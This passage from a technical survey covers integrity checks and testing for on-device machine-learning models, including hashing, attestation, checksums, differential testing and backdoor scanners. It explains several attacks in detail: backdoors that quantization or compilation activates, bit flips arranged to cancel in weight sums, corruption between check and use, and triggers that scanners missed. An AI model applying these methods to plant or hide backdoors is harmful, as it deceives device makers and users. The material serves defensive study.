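The signature and the hash would stop both DeepPayload and TYPHON if the attacker changed only the model file, because any change to the file changes its hash. *Guarding AI Models From Malicious Alterations in the AI PC Era*, by Flores, Lin and Reyes of the security company Trend Micro, shows how small an attacker's change can be. They altered one number in a picture-recognition model, and it then called every animal a goldfish. In another demonstration, they left the model intact and edited the text file that holds the animals' names. They recommend signing or hashing the model and validating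 the files that accompany it. Trend Micro sells a product for this purpose, but the advice doesn't depend on that product.

Secure boot matters because the program that compares the hashes is itself a file, and an attacker who can replace it can remove the comparison. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a design for protecting large language models on devices. The hardware verifies the bootloader, the operating system kernel and the list of hardware settings before any check of the model begins.

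MMGuard, an Android prototype developed by three of DeepPayload's five authors, rewrites an app's model and runtime so that the app verifies the model's hash at start-up and stops if the hash is wrong. It also scrambles some of the weights with a key derived from the app's signature, so a copy of the model performs badly in any other app. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard added an average of 449 milliseconds to initialisation, an increase of 50 to 69 per cent, and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. The extra time includes unscrambling the weights, so a hash check alone would presumably be faster. Half a second at start-up is tolerable for a photo app but might annoy someone waiting for a phone to unlock.

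For attestation, the server sends a new random number, and a protected part of the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and the hashes of the software. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a statement the device made before the attacker altered the device.

A statement about a device's software does not establish which model the device holds, and a genuine model could be running on altered software. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2025 design that covers both by issuing two statements, called Entity Attestation Tokens, one with claims about the device and the other with details of the model. A TEE signs the device statement, and the keys for the model statement are also kept in the secure area. If the model statement includes a version number, the maker can recognise a device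 that runs an old model whose signature is still valid.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues give no running time or memory use for this design, but both can be estimated for the hash. If software on a microcontroller needs 50 processor cycles per byte to compute SHA-256, a standard hash, a 250 KB model would take 12.5 million cycles, or about a tenth of a second at 120 MHz. The chip can read the model in small blocks, so hashing needs hardly any working memory. Even a small chip could therefore hash the model once at start-up, or once an hour for the maker's server. Hashing it before every inference is not feasible for a camera that starts one every 133 milliseconds.

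### The gap between checking and use

A home camera may run for months after starting up, but a hash check at load shows only that the model file was intact at that moment. If an attacker changes the model after the check, the device uses the changed version. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) demonstrated an attack in this gap on an Intel desktop computer whose processor and built-in graphics chip share memory. The processor loaded the model, the attack corrupted some of the weights, and the graphics chip then used the corrupted weights for every later inference. Over six combinations of model and number format, the attack succeeded on an average of 88.9 per cent of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 86.3 per cent. The model file never changed, so hashing it at load or afterwards would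 not reveal the attack.

The attacker in this experiment ran a program on the same computer as the model, knew the model and its software, had studied the computer's memory in advance, and could pause the program that ran the model. Malicious software on a phone might achieve some of this, although phone apps normally cannot pause one another. A microcontroller typically keeps its weights in flash memory and uses a kind of working memory that Rowhammer does not affect, so an attacker would need another way to cause faults, such as disturbing the supply voltage. BridgeHammer shows that the gap exists on one type of computer, but gives little evidence of how often attackers could exploit it in household products.

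Attestation has a similar gap. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that attestation certifies what software is installed on a device, but not what the device then computes. The paper builds on an extension called proof of execution. The server names a function, and the protected part of the chip signs a statement that the function ran to completion on a particular input and produced a particular output. If the function includes the code that reads the camera, the proof also covers the path from the sensor to the model. Proving each of a camera's 648,000 daily inferences would probably be excessive, but the server could request a few proofs at unpredictable times.

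Another way to narrow the gap is to watch for changes as they happen. IoTCloak, a 2025 prototype for microcontrollers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, does this with hardware watchpoints, a debugging feature that interrupts a program when anything writes to a chosen memory address. IoTCloak sets watchpoints on the memory that holds the model and the code that runs it. When a watchpoint detects a write, the chip passes control to its secure area, so the program that made the write cannot suppress the alarm. For sensitive data that the watchpoints cannot cover, IoTCloak computes SHA-256 hashes with a dedicated circuit.

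Watchpoints add almost no overhead while nothing writes to the model, because the chip monitors memory in hardware. But a chip has only a few watchpoints, and they generally respond to write instructions from the processor. A voltage disturbance that flips a bit involves no such instruction, so IoTCloak would presumably detect the change only if its hashes covered that part of memory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues don't report how long the hashes take, how often IoTCloak repeats them, or whether anyone has tried to bypass the watchpoints.

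For a large language model, even an occasional full hash is slow. A model with two billion 8-bit weights occupies 2 GB, and a processor that hashes 1 GB a second would need two seconds. AttestLLM therefore checks a few layers at a time. A timer in the TEE starts each check, and the TEE chooses the layers at random so that an attacker cannot predict them. It then checks each chosen layer's intermediate results for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the maker built into the layer. If the watermark is missing, the device resets. If the answer takes too long, the TEE stops the app, because an attacker could be fetching a clean copy of the layer.

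Random sampling eventually detects a lasting change, but slowly. Suppose an attacker has altered one layer of a 32-layer model, and the device checks four randomly chosen layers every hour. Each check has a 1 in 8 chance of including the altered layer. The chance of missing the change in all of the first n checks is (7/8)^n, which is about 7 per cent after 20 hours and below 1 per cent after 35. These figures assume that the check always recognises an altered layer, but a watermark is a looser test than a hash and might survive a single flipped bit.

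### Adding up the weights

Weight checksums are meant to be fast enough to run with every inference. The device divides the weights into groups, stores a short summary of each group in protected memory, and recalculates the summaries as it uses the weights. The detector RADAR works this way. HASHTAG, a 2021 design cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), uses hash signatures to detect faults while the model is in use.

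The simplest summary is the sum of the weights in a group. In an 8-bit integer, the top bit stands for −128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 lowers the weight by 128, and flipping it from 1 to 0 raises it by 128. For example, flipping the top bit of +3 (00000011) gives −125 (10000011). Attackers prefer the top bit because flipping it changes the weight most. The table shows a group of four weights; a real group would have many more.

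| State of the group | Weights | Plain sum | Sum with secret signs (+ − − +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −20, 45, 7 | 35 | −15 |
| One top bit flipped | −125, −20, 45, 7 | −93 | −143 |
| Two top bits flipped in opposite directions | −125, 108, 45, 7 | 35 | −271 |

The single flip is detectable because it changes the plain sum from 35 to −93. But if an attacker also flips the top bit of −20, that weight becomes 108 and the sum returns to 35.

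In masking, the device adds some weights and subtracts others, according to a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. With the pattern in the table, the two flips change the sum from −15 to −271 because the two altered weights have different signs. If the signs were the same, the changes would cancel out as before. If the pattern is random, an attacker who doesn't know it therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting a pair of flips past the check. An attack that needs ten such pairs, each in its own group, would go unnoticed about once in 1,000 attempts.

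The number of bits in the stored sum also matters. The numbers −15 and −271 differ by 256, so their last eight bits are the same. A check that stored only those eight bits to save memory would miss the attack despite the masking.

Interleaving groups distant weights instead of neighbouring ones. For example, the device might put the 1st, 1,001st and 2,001st weights in one group and the 2nd, 1,002nd and 2,002nd in the next. The neighbours 3 and −20 are then in different groups, and each flip changes its own group's sum by 128. To cancel a flip, the attacker needs an opposite flip in a distant weight from the same group. An attacker using Rowhammer may not find a suitable weak memory cell there. Using the same arrangement in every unit protects less against someone who has studied another unit, so the maker could give each unit its own.

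These sums take little space. A model with 250,000 weights in groups of 512 needs 489 sums, which occupy about 1.5 KB at three bytes each. Computing them takes one addition or subtraction per weight. Image-recognition models use many of their weights hundreds of times in a single inference, so this increases the total computation only slightly. A sum would also detect the single bit flip in a floating-point model if the device treated each weight's 32 bits as an integer.

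A group sum offers much less protection against an attacker who can rewrite the weights freely. The attacker can make the desired changes, then adjust a few unimportant weights until every plain sum is correct again. Secret signs make this harder, but only a cryptographic hash makes it infeasible. Sums are therefore best for detecting faults in memory, where the attacker has a limited choice of bits to change, and hashes are best for checking the file.

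Model-file and weight checks do not cover the runtime unless they include its code. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) harmed a model without changing any weight by flipping one bit in the code that carries out its calculations. They report that the attack evaded all known defences, generally because those defences protect the model and not the code that runs it. This code does not change between updates, so a device can hash it in the same way as the weights.

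### Checking a model through its answers

A hospital that licenses a compiled model for a wearable heart monitor may be unable to read the weights or hash them in memory. It can still run chosen inputs through the model and compare the results with those from the original. Ordinary inputs are poor for this purpose because a small change in the weights may leave the model's answer the same. For example, an image classifier's score for "person" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97.

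AID uses inputs near the decision boundary, where two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a camera reports a person when the score is above 0.5, and a test picture scores 0.51. A change to the model that lowers the score by 0.02 reverses the answer, so the tester needs to see only the label. Sensitive samples are also specially made inputs, but their user looks at the numbers that enter the model's last layer, which can reveal a change even if the label stays the same. Paul and Zuzak, who describe both methods, note that someone with access to the weights has to prepare the inputs.

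A user who has only the compiled model therefore depends on its owner for test inputs. The owner may refuse, because inputs near the decision boundary reveal something about how the model works, which the licence was meant to keep secret. A dishonest owner could also supply inputs that hide a manipulation. Michscan, the power-based check described earlier, avoids this dependence.

The small differences between chips described earlier are a particular problem for inputs near the boundary. A picture that scores 0.5001 on one device might score 0.4999 on another and cause a false alarm.

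Tests of a model's answers can miss the DeepPayload attack. Paul and Zuzak write that any change to an earlier layer's parameters is observable at the input to the last layer, but DeepPayload doesn't change those parameters. It adds a separate path from the model's input to its output, with a switch that passes on the original answer unchanged when the trigger is absent. Every sensitive sample and boundary picture without the trigger would then give the correct result, unless the trigger network wrongly detected a trigger in it. A hash of the file would reveal the change. Testing answers is therefore a fallback for people who cannot check the file's bytes, and it works better against altered weights than against added structure.

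### Unchanged models that still give wrong answers

A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that was present before signing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which concerns programs on servers, similarly notes that attestation proves the identity of code, not that the code is benign. A measured hash indicates trustworthy code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it. Nobody can read a neural network's weights the way an auditor reads source code, so a maker has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

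An attacker can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, altered the preprocessing code of Android apps. For example, if the altered code turns every picture upside down, a model trained on upright people may fail to recognise people in the pictures. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 81.56 per cent of 320 apps that use ML Kit, Google's machine-learning software for apps. The model's hash stayed correct because the attack did not change the model.

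As with DeepPayload, the attacker had to repackage the app, so a signature check on the whole app would detect the change. A signature should therefore cover everything between the sensor and the alert: preprocessing code, runtime, model, labels and thresholds.

### Where to run the check

Huang and colleagues object that MMGuard and similar designs run their checks where an attacker can interfere with them. The app contains the code that verifies the hash, so someone who can take the app apart can find that code, remove it and repackage the app. MMGuard makes tampering with a model harder but does not prevent it.

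Moving the check into a TEE solves this only if the TEE reads the model from the memory that the runtime actually uses. If the TEE gets the model file through the operating system instead, a compromised operating system can supply a clean copy while running an altered one. AttestLLM makes this substitution harder by choosing layers at random and setting a time limit, though a fast enough attacker might still meet the limit.

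Designers can close the gap more completely by running the model inside the TEE, but the protected memory is often too small. T-Slices, a prototype that Huang and colleagues describe, cuts each layer into pieces that fit, loads them in turn and keeps the rest encrypted in ordinary memory. TZ-LLM, a prototype for language models on phones, expands the protected memory as needed and gives the TEE access to the accelerator. It takes 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer than an unprotected model to produce the first piece of text, and 1.3 to 4.9 per cent longer for the rest. These delays seem acceptable. According to Huang and colleagues, the larger obstacle is that phones lack widely adopted software for running any model in a TEE without special work for each model format and chip.

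The shortage of protected memory limits checks much less than it limits inference. A TEE that only computes a hash can read a model of any size a few kilobytes at a time. A maker who cannot fit a model into the TEE can still use the TEE to check it, although an attacker has some time to act between checks.

All these designs protect a device's owner against other people more reliably than they protect the maker against the owner. An owner can open the case, replace the flash memory, or install an altered app after disabling the phone's protections. Such tampering can affect other people. Li, Hua and colleagues altered a face-authentication app so that it mistook a person holding a handwritten sign for someone else. If a bank relied on such an app to confirm its customers' identity, a fraudster could alter the copy on his own phone to impersonate a customer.

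The bank could require an attestation before each payment and refuse phones that failed it. The signing key is inside the chip, so the fraudster would have to extract it or defeat the TEE, which is much harder than editing an app. The maker of a camera that works offline has no comparable service to withhold from a device that fails the check.

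## Controlled tests of model behaviour before and after installation

A model that passes every integrity check described above may still work badly or contain a backdoor inserted before the maker signed it. To find out, testers have to run the model and examine its answers. The version they run matters because engineers usually train and test a model at full precision on a computer and then convert it for the device, which can change its behaviour.

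Small differences between chips can also change a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues explain that the runtime on a phone also chooses between the ordinary processor, the graphics chip and the NPU, depending on which operations each supports and how much memory is free. A test on the maker's computer doesn't cover the model's conversion for the device or the device's chip, so the version to test is the one on the device.

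### A backdoor that conversion activates

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues built models with a backdoor that has no effect at full precision but becomes active when the weights are converted to 8-bit integers. They used the standard converters of PyTorch Mobile and TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT).

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose a simple camera model reports a person when a score exceeds 0.5. A visitor carries a white patch that covers 36 pixels, and the rest of the picture contributes 0.95 to the score. The model multiplies the value of each patch pixel, which is 1 when white and 0 when dark, by a weight of −0.011. Conversion with a scale of 0.02 rounds each weight to a whole number of steps of 0.02. The weight of −0.011 is −0.55 steps, which rounds to −1 step, so the converted weight is −0.02.

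| Version | Score without the patch | Score with the patch | Person reported with the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.95 | 0.95 − 36 × 0.011 = 0.554 | Yes |
| After conversion | 0.95 | 0.95 − 36 × 0.020 = 0.230 | No |

Rounding changes each weight by only 0.009, but the attacker has chosen the weights so that all 36 changes have the same sign and add up to 0.324. In a model that nobody had tampered with, the rounding errors would be positive about as often as negative, and their sum would typically be about 0.035, too small to change this decision.

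Ma and colleagues prepare a multi-layer model in two stages. They first train it with an ordinary backdoor by adding the trigger to 1 per cent of the training pictures and giving those pictures the attacker's label. Then they retrain it to label triggered pictures correctly at full precision, while keeping each weight within half a rounding step of its earlier value. During retraining they also penalise any change in the rounded weights. Converting the model to lower precision therefore restores the backdoored version almost exactly.

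The tests used three model designs on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, with a white square of 6 by 6 pixels as the trigger. At full precision, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 0.2 to 1.0 per cent of cases, which is consistent with ordinary mistakes. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, it did so in 98.8 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most 0.15 percentage points lower than a clean converted model's, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software could not prevent the attack, because the cause is the general method of converting a finished model.

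Ma and colleagues give several reasons why users tend to test the full-precision version anyway. Most backdoor scanners are designed for floating-point models, and one original may have several converted versions, each needing its own test. Converted models can also be very slow on an ordinary computer. On the researchers' machine, one picture took about 6 seconds, so one pass through 50,000 training pictures would have taken about 83 hours. They wrote an emulator that stores the integers as floating-point numbers, which cut the time for a pass to about 2 minutes. A tester could run large tests in such an emulator and repeat a smaller set on the device.

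Adding a little random noise to the full-precision weights before conversion can disrupt the backdoor. In the experiments, this changed most of the affected integers by no more than 1 and reduced the attack's success rate without noticeably reducing accuracy. Somewhat more noise raised the success rate again, because it partly undid the retraining that had hidden the backdoor. Ma and colleagues recommend the method as a precaution that takes little effort, but a maker who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure whether the chosen amount of noise has helped or harmed.

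### Backdoors from converters and compilers

A dishonest conversion tool can add a backdoor to a clean model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, describe an attack called QuRA that controls only the direction of rounding:

stored integer = ⌊weight / scale⌋ + r, where r is 0 or 1

The brackets mean rounding down. An untampered converter normally chooses the r that gives the nearest integer, which is how the weight 0.731 became 37 in the earlier example. QuRA can store 36 instead if that strengthens the backdoor. The tampered tool builds a trigger from the few sample pictures that users usually supply for conversion. It then calculates how each weight affects the trigger and ordinary accuracy, rounds some weights in the attacker's favour, and uses the rest to offset any lost accuracy.

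QuRA's trigger worked nearly 100 per cent of the time in most experiments. On VGG-16, a common image model, it always worked, and accuracy fell by 0.8 per cent. Testing the original model does not reveal the attack, because the original is clean. A maker who still has the original could compare it with the converted model to find weights that the conversion tool did not round to the nearest integer. Such weights would not prove an attack, because some legitimate converters also round this way to improve accuracy.

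In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that manipulating the rounding during quantisation had a much clearer effect at 4 bits than at 8, where each step is smaller. They also point out that earlier quantisation backdoors, which the attacker prepares during training, can fail if the user converts the model in a different way from the one the attacker expected. Ma and colleagues' attack still worked under two other TensorFlow Lite settings, but all three settings round the weights identically and differ only in how they treat activations.

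Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor. A compiler translates a model into fast code for a particular chip, and may change the order of additions as it does so. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of less than about one millionth between the outputs of original and compiled models, then found a way to exploit them.

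The attacker sets a threshold in an early layer. When the trigger is present, a value in that layer stays just below the threshold in the original model but rises just above it in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to give a chosen answer whenever the value crosses the threshold. Across six image models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, the trigger succeeded no more often than chance before compilation and 96.6 to 100 per cent of the time afterwards. Four backdoor scanners found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

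The experiments used a server processor and a graphics card, not phones or microcontrollers. The attack also relies on floating-point arithmetic. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, so a fully quantised model would probably give this attacker less to exploit. However, chips can still differ in how they round results between layers.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also searched for accidental triggers in 100 popular models that nobody had manipulated, and found them in 31. They looked for pictures for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny numerical difference would change the label. They then reduced each picture to the part that still changed the label at least 80 per cent of the time when random values replaced the rest. The remaining patterns were large. Compilation can therefore change borderline decisions in ordinary models, but this is much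 less serious than a backdoor that lets an attacker choose the answer.

### Feeding the same inputs to both versions

In differential testing, a tester gives the original and installed models the same inputs and investigates any differences. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Feed identical prepared pictures to both models, bypassing the camera, so that lens and sensor noise play no part.
2. Compare the labels and scores, allowing for the small differences that rounding normally causes.
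3. If a difference is too large, convert the installed model's integers back to real values and compare the two models layer by layer.
4. Find the first layer where the difference exceeds the tolerance, and check how the converter and chip handled it.
5. Repeat the test for each chip that may run the model.

Suppose the original model gives a visitor a score of 0.62 for "person" and the installed model gives 0.48. If the two models' outputs agree to within one rounding step in each of the first seven layers but differ by forty steps in the eighth, the fault is probably in the eighth layer. That layer may contain an operation that the accelerator performs incorrectly.

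Chen, Peng and colleagues distinguish three standards for such a comparison. The strictest requires the two models to give exactly the same scores for every possible input. The second requires only the same label for each input. Neither is practical here, because compilation changes the scores slightly and nobody can try every input. Testers can check only the third, which requires the labels to agree on a sample of inputs.

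That third standard misses the compiler backdoor. The manipulated models and their compiled versions gave the same label for 99.91 to 100 per cent of ordinary test pictures, compared with 99.94 to 100 per cent for clean models. A few disagreements in 10,000 pictures would therefore not distinguish a manipulated model from a clean one. Comparing layers would not help, because on ordinary pictures the value stays below the threshold in both versions. Differential testing also misses an ordinary backdoor, because both versions respond to the trigger in the same way. It works best for finding conversion errors and faulty chip software, which can affect many ordinary inputs.

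### Adversarial examples on small devices

Robustness testing measures how often altered inputs fool the model as the alterations get larger. It is usually easiest to compute them on a computer, where the tester has the full-precision model. The fast gradient sign method, mentioned earlier, uses this formula:

altered input = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original input, J measures the model's error relative to the correct answer, and ε is the attack strength. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether raising each input value would increase or reduce the error. The method changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

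A test like this is useful only if the altered inputs also fool the model on the device. Researchers at Bosch tested this on two small computers. Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, put a model for handwritten digits on a Raspberry Pi and one that recognises three hand gestures on an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB of memory. They report these shares of wrong answers:

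| Attack strength | Digits on Raspberry Pi | Gestures on ESP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| 0.3 (0.31 for digits) | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| 0.9 | not tested | 95.8% |

The paper gives exact success rates for both the small device and the original computer at two attack strengths, 0.31 for digits and 0.9 for gestures. At each strength, the rates on the two machines were identical. Shah and colleagues conclude that running a model on a small device does not protect it from adversarial examples.

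The experiment supports that conclusion for these two models and one simple attack. The paper doesn't report converting either model to 8 bits, which is the step most likely to make a difference. The alterations were also large. If the digit pictures used the common scale from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.31 changes each pixel by about 79 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would notice. The AdvScan experiments of 2026, described earlier, also used altered inputs on real microcontrollers, but they measured how well a monitor detected those inputs, not how many still worked after the model was moved from a computer.

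An attack computed on the original model can also underestimate how vulnerable the installed one is, because rounding may spoil some altered inputs that an attacker could easily repair. A tester should therefore also optimise inputs against the converted version, using an emulator like Ma and colleagues' or many trial inputs on the device. The measured success rate is a minimum, since a more skilled attacker may succeed more often. Feeding files directly to the model bypasses the camera. To test the camera as well, testers have to put printed or displayed pictures in front of the lens, much as certification laboratories do when they try to fool face unlock.

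### Poor light, noise and other natural disturbances

Conversion can make a model less accurate on pictures taken in rain, in darkness or through a dirty lens, even if it keeps its accuracy on clear pictures. The converter uses sample inputs to choose the range of activations that the integers will represent. Suppose the samples are daytime pictures and the converter chooses a scale of 0.05 for one layer. The layer's 256 integer values then cover the range from 0 to 12.75. If an infrared picture taken at night produces an activation of 20 in the original model, the installed model stores it as 12.75.

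Ma and colleagues converted a model for CIFAR-10 photographs using different sets of sample pictures. Its accuracy was 92.7 per cent with 100 samples from CIFAR-10, 91.4 per cent with samples from a similar collection, and 90.9 per cent with traffic signs. Those tests used ordinary photographs. The loss could be larger in conditions that are absent from the sample pictures, so a maker should include night scenes among the samples and test the model on them separately.

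A tester can darken pictures, blur them or add noise, each at several strengths, and run both the original and the installed model on the results. Comparing the results picture by picture gives more information than comparing two accuracy figures. Suppose the original model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 dark pictures and the installed model 880. If only the original is right on 35 pictures and only the installed model is right on 15, the difference is probably real. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100 tests.

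Artificial darkening does not reproduce everything a sensor does at night, so the tester also needs recordings from the actual camera. Such tests also help detect attacks. If a model often misses people in heavy rain in testing, a missed person on a rainy night is weak evidence of an attack.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to pictures of anything else. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's label, so the pattern for that label should be unusually small. The scanner measures how unusual it is with an anomaly index:

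index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 for a label with an unusually small pattern counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the smallest patterns for a camera's five labels cover 82, 95, 88, 20 and 90 pixels. The median is 88 and the median absolute deviation is 6, so the label with 20 pixels has an index of 68 / 8.9, or about 7.6.

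This rule cannot work for a model with only two labels, such as "person" and "no person". Both sizes are equally far from the median, so each has an index of about 0.67, however small one of them is. A tester would have to compare the sizes with those from clean models instead.

STRIP, also from 2019, examines individual inputs. It makes perhaps 20 copies of a picture, blends each strongly with another picture, and runs the model on all of them. The answers for an ordinary picture should vary, but a trigger may cause the same answer for every blend. STRIP measures the variation as entropy. In a simplified version that counts only labels, an ordinary picture whose blends produce "person" 9 times, "pet" 6 times and "vehicle" 5 times has an entropy of 1.54 bits. If all 20 blends produce "pet", the entropy is 0 and the picture is suspicious.

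STRIP can recognise a trigger only when a picture contains one, so it is more useful as an input detector than as a test before release. It is also slow. A camera that runs 7.5 inferences a second would need 2.8 seconds to check each frame using the original picture and 20 blends.

Ma and colleagues tried both methods, and two others called ABS and MNTD, on their converted models. ABS stimulates parts of the network to find suspicious ones, and MNTD is a classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. The researchers then made the backdoor source-specific, so that the trigger works only on pictures of certain kinds of object. The backdoor still succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time.

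| Scanner | What the tester needs | Trigger that works on any picture | Source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients and some ordinary inputs | Flagged 4 of 9 models | Missed: index 0.96, threshold 2 |
| STRIP | Model's answers, ordinary inputs to blend, an input with the trigger | Triggered inputs stood out clearly | Missed |
| ABS | Access to the model's activations | Missed | Missed: score 53.7%, threshold 88% |
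| MNTD | Many clean and backdoored models for training; output scores | Missed | Missed: 53.1%, where guessing gives 50% |

Neural Cleanse flagged only four of the nine models, and the paper's text and table disagree about which four. This is a poor result, because the trigger was a small white square, which Ma and colleagues chose as the kind that should be easiest to find. On the full-precision versions, where the backdoor was dormant, Neural Cleanse correctly stayed below its threshold for eight models. It flagged the ninth but identified the wrong labels.

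Neural Cleanse and ABS use gradients and activations that a TensorFlow Lite file does not provide. To use either scanner on a converted model, the tester has to extract the weights, rebuild the model in floating-point form and imitate the integer arithmetic. A maker who bought only the converted file may not have the information to do this.

The largest organised test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and ran a series of competitions with the US standards institute NIST. In each round, research teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on a mixture of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The models ranged from image recognition models to malware detectors and language models.

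Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare two main approaches to detection in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set to compare them with, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing power and was arguably the most successful method in the competitions. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding.

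Weight analysis seems a natural choice for the small models in cameras and wearables, but a maker would need reference models converted with the same tool, because quantisation changes the statistics of the weights. In TrojAI, techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. A scanner that works well on a doorbell's image model may need similar work before it can check the model in a smart speaker.

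TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself. If most training pictures of cows have a grassy background, for example, the model may associate grass with cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. When a scanner flags a model, the tester may therefore be unable to tell whether somebody manipulated it, though the weakness needs attention either way. Reese and colleagues regard removing trojans completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

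### How many patterns a random test would have to try

Scanners reconstruct triggers by calculation because trying patterns at random is hopeless. On a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a square of 6 by 6 pixels can occupy 27 × 27 = 729 positions. If each of its 36 pixels is either black or white, the number of possible triggers is:

729 × 2³⁶ ≈ 50 trillion

A camera that runs 7.5 inferences a second would need about 212,000 years to try them all on a single picture. A data centre running a million a second would need about 19 months. In full colour, however, each pixel has three values with 256 levels each, so the square alone allows 256¹⁰⁸ patterns, a number with 261 digits.

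Backdoors often respond to imperfect copies of their trigger, so random tests are more likely to find them. Suppose the black-and-white trigger still works with up to four wrong pixels if it is in the right place. About 67,000 patterns would then activate the backdoor, and a random pattern in a random position would succeed about once in 750 million attempts. A million random tests would have roughly a 0.13 per cent chance of finding the backdoor.

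Testers can do better by trying simple patterns first. Testing a plain white square in all 729 positions takes the camera 97 seconds per picture and would find the trigger that Ma and colleagues used. To cover a source-specific backdoor, testers would repeat the test on pictures of every kind of object the model recognises. An attacker who expects such a test can choose a less obvious pattern.

### What a maker can claim, and when to test again

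If a model passes these tests, its maker can justifiably claim, for example, that on the camera's own chip, version 4.2 of the model gave the same label as the original for 9,995 of 10,000 test pictures, and that a named scanner found no small trigger that works on every picture. The maker can also report the model's accuracy in poor light and under a named attack at a stated strength. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would limit the error rate only for inputs like those tested. The undetectability theorem described earlier also rules out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor.

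The claim also applies only to the combination of model, converter, runtime and chip that the maker tested. In one experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues aimed the compiler backdoor at a single compiler running on a graphics card. The trigger succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on that combination and about 10.8 per cent on five others, roughly the rate of guessing among ten labels. A maker who tested only those five would judge the model harmless, but a later change of compiler or chip could activate the backdoor.

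New weights require the full set of tests, and so does a new conversion, even if the full-precision model is unchanged. After an update to the runtime or the accelerator's software, the maker should at least repeat the differential and robustness tests on each supported chip. Searching for triggers is harder in compiled code, which usually lacks the functions that calculate gradients, but the tester can still try simple patterns or use STRIP on suspicious inputs.

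Keeping the old test pictures lets the maker check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The maker should also add new pictures each time, because a supplier who has seen the old ones can tune a model to pass the test. Comparing an old model with a new one requires different rules from comparing an original with its converted copy, because an improved model is supposed to give some different answers. The tester has to examine those differences and decide which are improvements.

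A camera maker who supplies all the software can hold back an update until the tests are finished. Makers of phone apps have less control over the timing, because an operating-system update can change the runtime or the accelerator's software without any change to the app. They therefore need to test new system versions before customers install them.

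## Measurements of shipped apps and chips, and surveys of practice

The tests described so far show what a maker can do to protect an embedded model, but not how many makers do it. To find out, several research groups have downloaded Android apps in bulk and examined the models inside. They counted protections against theft, but did not record whether an app could detect an attack.

### How many apps encrypt their models

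Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps. Of these, 12,711 came from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their program ModelXRay unpacked each app and searched it for machine-learning libraries and for files that looked like models. It found models in 1,468 apps, about 3 per cent. In 602 of these, or 41 per cent, the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

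ModelXRay detects encryption by a file's entropy, which measures how evenly its bytes are distributed. If all 256 byte values occur equally often, as they nearly do after encryption, the entropy is 8 bits per byte. A file in which half the bytes are zero and the rest are spread evenly over the other values has an entropy of about 5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and excluded compressed files. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, so the two groups were easy to tell apart. In a very small file, however, even random bytes are distributed slightly unevenly, so an encrypted model of less than about 18 KB would usually fall just below the threshold and count as unprotected.

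ModelXRay also missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning, or 14 per cent, mostly because they used uncommon software. The paper gives 6.8 per cent because it divides the 30 by all 438 apps in the check, including those without machine learning. The researchers later examined 23 Google Play apps that ModelXRay had listed as encrypted and found that two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning. Another 109 apps contained machine-learning libraries but no model, so they have to download one after installation, and the count doesn't show how well they protect it.

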